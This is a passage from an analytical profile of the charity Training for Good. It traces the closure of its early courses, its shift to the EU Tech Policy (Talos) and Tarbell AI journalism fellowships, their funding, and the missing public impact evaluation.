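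The founders called the grantmaking pilot a failure and doubted the value of the negotiation course. They closed the other programmes largely because they had spread themselves too thinly and wanted to concentrate on the fellowship. With only three founders, one of them half time, this was probably right. They had no specific complaint about most of the programmes they closed, so the closures are weak evidence that short courses don't work.

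Under their own test, the founders had until September 2022 to show better results than similar control groups. The update contains ratings, self-reports and observed job changes, but no control group for any programme. The job changes after the policy course could count towards the first sign they had been looking for, which was more people entering high-impact careers.

Control groups would not have helped much with the smallest programmes. Suppose three of ten participants changed jobs, against one of ten similar people who had not taken the course. If the course made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 29% of the time. The founders could try a lot of things by running many small pilots, but each had too few participants for them to learn whether it worked. They would have done better to commit to a comparison group for one or two of the larger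 programmes, and to follow participants in the rest for a year.

They also did not expect to write up detailed lessons from the closed programmes soon, though they offered to share their materials with anyone who wanted to continue one. They had justified the first year as a way to learn, and a few pages on what went wrong in each pilot would have helped the next organisation that tried something similar.

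## How did it come to concentrate on AI and technology policy?

In March 2022, Training for Good invited EU citizens to apply for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which would help them start careers in regulating new technologies, "especially AI and cybersecurity". None of the charity's earlier programmes had been about AI. At the time, most of its courses had not yet finished and its grantmaking pilot was about to begin. The fellowship continued after the courses ended.

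### The first fellowship

Fellows started with a six-week online study group on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Each week they had about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion. They then spent a week in Brussels, where they attended workshops, heard from experts and met people who worked in policy. Some went on to spend three or four months at a host organisation, such as the think tanks The Future Society or the Centre for European Policy Studies. The others got a month of help applying for jobs at the European Commission, in party politics or elsewhere in EU policy.

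The founders thought many good candidates never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice at applications. Placements also gave fellows real work for an institution that could use it, which the grantmaking course had not done. But the hosts took part in the interviews, so every fellow on a placement had already impressed an employer in the field. Some might have found a similar internship on their own.

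Talos Network later reported 32 applications in 2022, and 12 people took part. In November, Training for Good reported that six of them were on four-month placements and four had received help with applications. The other two were using what they had learned in other ways, such as connecting policy with research during a PhD at Stanford. But the founders also wrote twice in the same update that they had placed seven fellows. They did not explain the difference, though one fellow could have finished early.

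The fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 4.9 out of 5 on average. They gave this rating after the study group and the week in Brussels, so it probably reflects the training more than the placements.

### Keeping only the placement programmes

In its November 2022 update, the charity announced that from then on it would run only fellowships that place people in the first five years of a career, or people changing careers, directly into fields that are hard to enter. It had chosen two such fields, policy and journalism.

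The founders wanted to do fewer things well. They also argued that a placement removes steps from the theory of change, because the fellow starts at a think tank straight away. The remaining uncertainty is whether the fellow stays in the field and does useful work there.

They also expected clear feedback within about six months, because by then they would know whether the fellows had full-time job offers. This was optimistic, since results on the charity's main measure, career changes adjusted for their impact and for what would have happened anyway, usually took more than 12 months, according to a later profile by Charity Entrepreneurship.

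Another reason was that the founders thought they would be good at it. They saw the work as mainly finding entry-level openings, arranging placements and mentors with partner organisations, and choosing candidates. They had no background in AI, but thought none of this required expertise in the careers themselves. This was only partly right, since someone has to judge which think tanks do useful work and which applicants would add to it. A year later, when Training for Good advertised for people to take over the fellowship, it asked for "a strong understanding of AI governance".

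The founders also wrote that the fellowship appeared far more valuable than anything else they had tried. In November 2022 they were mostly judging its format. The placements had begun only about two months earlier, and the founders had themselves arranged and paid for the seven they counted as a success. Job offers would have been better evidence, but it was too early to expect many.

These arguments are for getting more people from the movement into neglected careers, and none of them is about AI. The founders still named factory farming and global poverty among the problems those careers might address, along with existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future). They also mentioned a third programme they were not ready to announce, but Charity Entrepreneurship's later profile lists only the two fellowships.

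### How the subject narrowed to AI

The policy fellowship needed little change. When Training for Good opened applications for the second edition, also in November 2022, the fellowship was for careers in regulating emerging technologies, "mainly AI". The announcement of the third edition, *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open*, centred on the safe and responsible deployment of AI "and related technologies". Placements also became longer and stipends larger.

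| Edition | Stated subject | Whole programme | Placement | Usual monthly stipend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Emerging technologies, "especially AI and cybersecurity" | About 5 months | 3–4 months | €1,250–1,750 |
| 2023 | Emerging technologies, "mainly AI" | Up to 8 months | About 5 months | €1,750–2,250 |
| Early 2024 | Emerging technologies, with safe AI at the core | 7 months | 4–6 months | Up to €2,250 |

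The founders now argued for focusing on the EU because they believed that AI could cause a global catastrophe, that governments could reduce the risk, and that people working on AI safety were neglecting Brussels. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a broad law on the technology. Training for Good expected fellows to work on the technical standards that would follow the Act, on its enforcement and on future revisions. Some might also work on international controls over the chips used for AI.

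Enforcement mattered to the founders partly because of the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread when global companies follow them everywhere or other governments copy them. If companies could ignore the Act in Europe, they would have little reason to follow it elsewhere. This is a good argument for working on the Act, but it does less to show how much a recent graduate at a think tank could change.

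The charity still covered cybersecurity in autumn 2023, when its post *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act* pointed readers to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The post also suggested work against disinformation, specifically campaigns that use AI.

The journalism programme changed much more. Training for Good had designed the Tarbell Fellowship as a one-year programme for early-career journalists who wanted to cover subjects such as global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. Fellows would get $35,000 to $50,000, a call with an experienced journalist every two weeks, weekly online training and a fortnight in Oxford in March 2023. More than 950 people applied for up to ten places, about thirty times as many as for the first policy fellowship.

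By July 2023 Crosson, posting as Cillian_, was recruiting someone to design and teach AI courses for early-career journalists and EU policymakers. On 1 September, fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (2023) described the fellowship as one for journalists interested in covering AI. Charity Entrepreneurship described it the same way, and hoped the journalists would encourage effective regulation. The descriptions no longer mentioned poverty or animal welfare, and the charity no longer had a programme for people who wanted to work on either.

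The founders didn't give a reason for this change in their announcements. ChatGPT came out about two weeks after the November update and turned AI into a major news story, which probably explains much of the change. The change also had a practical advantage, since one person could now teach AI governance to both groups of fellows.

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch author who later founded an organisation with van Putten, writes in The School for Moral Ambition's *After 10 Years of Writing, It's Time to Take Action* (2024) that van Putten recognised AI's importance "several years before ChatGPT was even on the horizon". That may be true, but the programmes don't show it, since the charity announced the policy fellowship only eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

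Bregman also describes the fellows as experts whom van Putten drew away from big technology companies, though the fellowship had mainly advertised to students and recent graduates. He credits the fellows with significant contributions to the AI Act. Charity Entrepreneurship said more modestly that some former fellows were advising members of the European Parliament and key institutions on the Act.

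### Who paid for the fellowships

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to protect future generations, helped pay for the first policy fellowship. Training for Good thanked the fund in its March 2022 announcement. For the second edition, the charity thanked the EA Infrastructure Fund. It did not state an amount for either fund.

Longterm Wiki, a third-party grant database, fills some of the gap, though it is less reliable than the funders' own records. Its *12-month budget* lists $593,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in October 2022, for 4.5 full-time salaries and stipends to help trainees enter "AI governance, journalism, etc". If the date is right, the founders had asked for money for their narrower plan before they announced it. Its *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists another $114,000 from the same fund, and the description matches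 the 2023 policy fellowship.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, became the main funder. It originally listed a grant for the Tarbell Fellowship and general operating costs at $575,000. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's recommended grants, dates the grant to September 2023 and, after an update in February 2025, lists it at $999,000.

Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records two more grants, totalling $461,069, which covered two cohorts and some operating costs. Good Ventures dates both grants to January 2025, but at least part of the money probably arrived earlier. The fellowship had a new name by January 2025, and Training for Good had written in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy was its main funder and that it had money for the policy fellowship until about the end of 2024.

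After the policy fellowship became a separate organisation, it received $662,378, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*. Good Ventures dates that grant to July 2024 and lists two further grants totalling $1,493,840. Together these grants come to about $3.6 million, roughly twenty times what the founders had received to start the charity.

The grant notices and the founders' posts don't show that a funder asked for the change of focus. Crosson was looking for an AI trainer about two months before the date of the Tarbell grant, which suggests that the change began with the founders. But they may already have been talking to Open Philanthropy by then, and founders tend to notice which plans attract money.

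Evidence is clearer that funding later affected where fellows could work. In its November 2025 appeal, *Support Talos AI policy placements*, Talos Network said that government institutions and think tanks can be reluctant to take staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. It asked other donors for €200,000, partly to pay for placements in European government institutions.

### Talos and Tarbell become separate organisations

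By December 2023 about 30 people had been policy fellows. Training for Good announced that it would turn the fellowship into a new organisation, the Talos Institute, and run it twice a year. It advertised for an executive director to lead the institute and decide what else it should do. The search evidently didn't lead to a lasting appointment, because in November 2024 Crosson was still the interim director and was about to leave to concentrate on Tarbell.

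By then the institute had become Talos Network. Conrad wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Training for Good had split into Talos and Tarbell, each with a budget of more than $1.5 million that year. Talos Network had 66 graduates and had received nearly 1,000 applications for its spring 2025 cohort, but it had money only until January and warned that it might have to consider pausing its work. Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing. The later Open Philanthropy grants presumably kept the organisation going.

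Talos told donors that $18,000 would pay for one more placement. Its planned budget for 2025 was about $2.9 million, mainly for 35 to 40 new fellows, or roughly $72,500 to $83,000 each. The budget also covered a new type of fellowship and a new chief executive, so the true average was probably lower. A figure closer to the average is still more useful than $18,000 for comparing Talos with other charities, because a placement also depends on staff, recruitment and training.

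Talos Network now has 130 alumni and, like the organisation that launched Training for Good, has started helping people found new organisations. It is piloting an incubator within its fellowship and plans a separate intensive cohort in February 2027 for founders of European AI governance organisations. Some alumni have already co-founded such organisations without an incubator, including the KIRA Center and the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

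Its Policy Leaders Programme, for people with at least ten years' experience, also resembles the executive retreat that Training for Good planned but seems never to have run. The programme offers much more than a week's introduction, though. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists mentoring, placements and €5,000 a month, with applications closing on 6 December 2026.

Crosson remains at Tarbell, which has kept its focus on AI. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a post that Crosson requested but did not review, a staff member writes that the fellowship has received more than 2,000 applications and placed fellows at outlets including Bloomberg, The Guardian and Time.

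Van Putten is executive director of the School for Moral Ambition, which he and Bregman founded with others to move talented professionals into work on serious social problems. Bregman says Training for Good's fellowship gave them the model. AI is the school's newest cause, and van Putten leads its European programme, according to the school's *Policy Expert AI in Europe*. Thompson returned to Charity Entrepreneurship, where the three founders met, and now runs its incubation programme.

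### The missing evaluation

In November 2022 the founders promised an outside review, partly to guard against motivated reasoning. They planned it for the second half of 2023 and intended to publish it by default. They would estimate how much good each fellow could expect to do over a lifetime, subtract the good the fellow would have done anyway, and credit the programme with a share of the difference. The results were supposed to help them decide whether to expand or close each fellowship.

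Charity Entrepreneurship later dated the review of the policy fellowship to October 2023 and a follow-up on Tarbell to March 2024. In December 2023, Training for Good said the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results early in 2024. It had already decided to double the size of the policy fellowship because "initial indicators" were good.

No public report seems to have followed. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes had published about their results and found no retrospective or impact report from Talos. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, also noted that Talos had reported its main result, that 58 of 83 alumni had moved into relevant jobs, only in a donation appeal.

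That is a success rate of 70%, and Talos Network says the results include jobs at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the same appeal described an active alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 can't include all the alumni. The others may have graduated too recently to be counted, though Talos didn't say so.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship that Thomas-Walters also examined, replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had not published the results. He said it had probably done the same for its other large grantees, which include Talos. Training for Good had also planned to show its own review to donors in full. The funders may therefore know much more than applicants and small donors do.

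Thomas-Walters suggested comparing fellows with applicants who had only just missed a place. Talos could do this with little effort, since it rejects hundreds of people a year and many of them list their jobs online. If it looked up 83 near misses and half now worked in AI policy or safety, the 20-point gap between them and the fellows would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 60% did, the smaller gap could easily be due to chance, and Talos would need to follow more people.

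Such a comparison would show whether the fellowship helps people into the field. A commenter on Talos's appeal asked the harder question of whether fellows do more to reduce the risks from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. The best evidence Talos has is a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, in which AI safety organisations ranked Talos second as a source of policy talent. Employers evidently like its fellows, but the ranking doesn't show how good the next candidate would have been.
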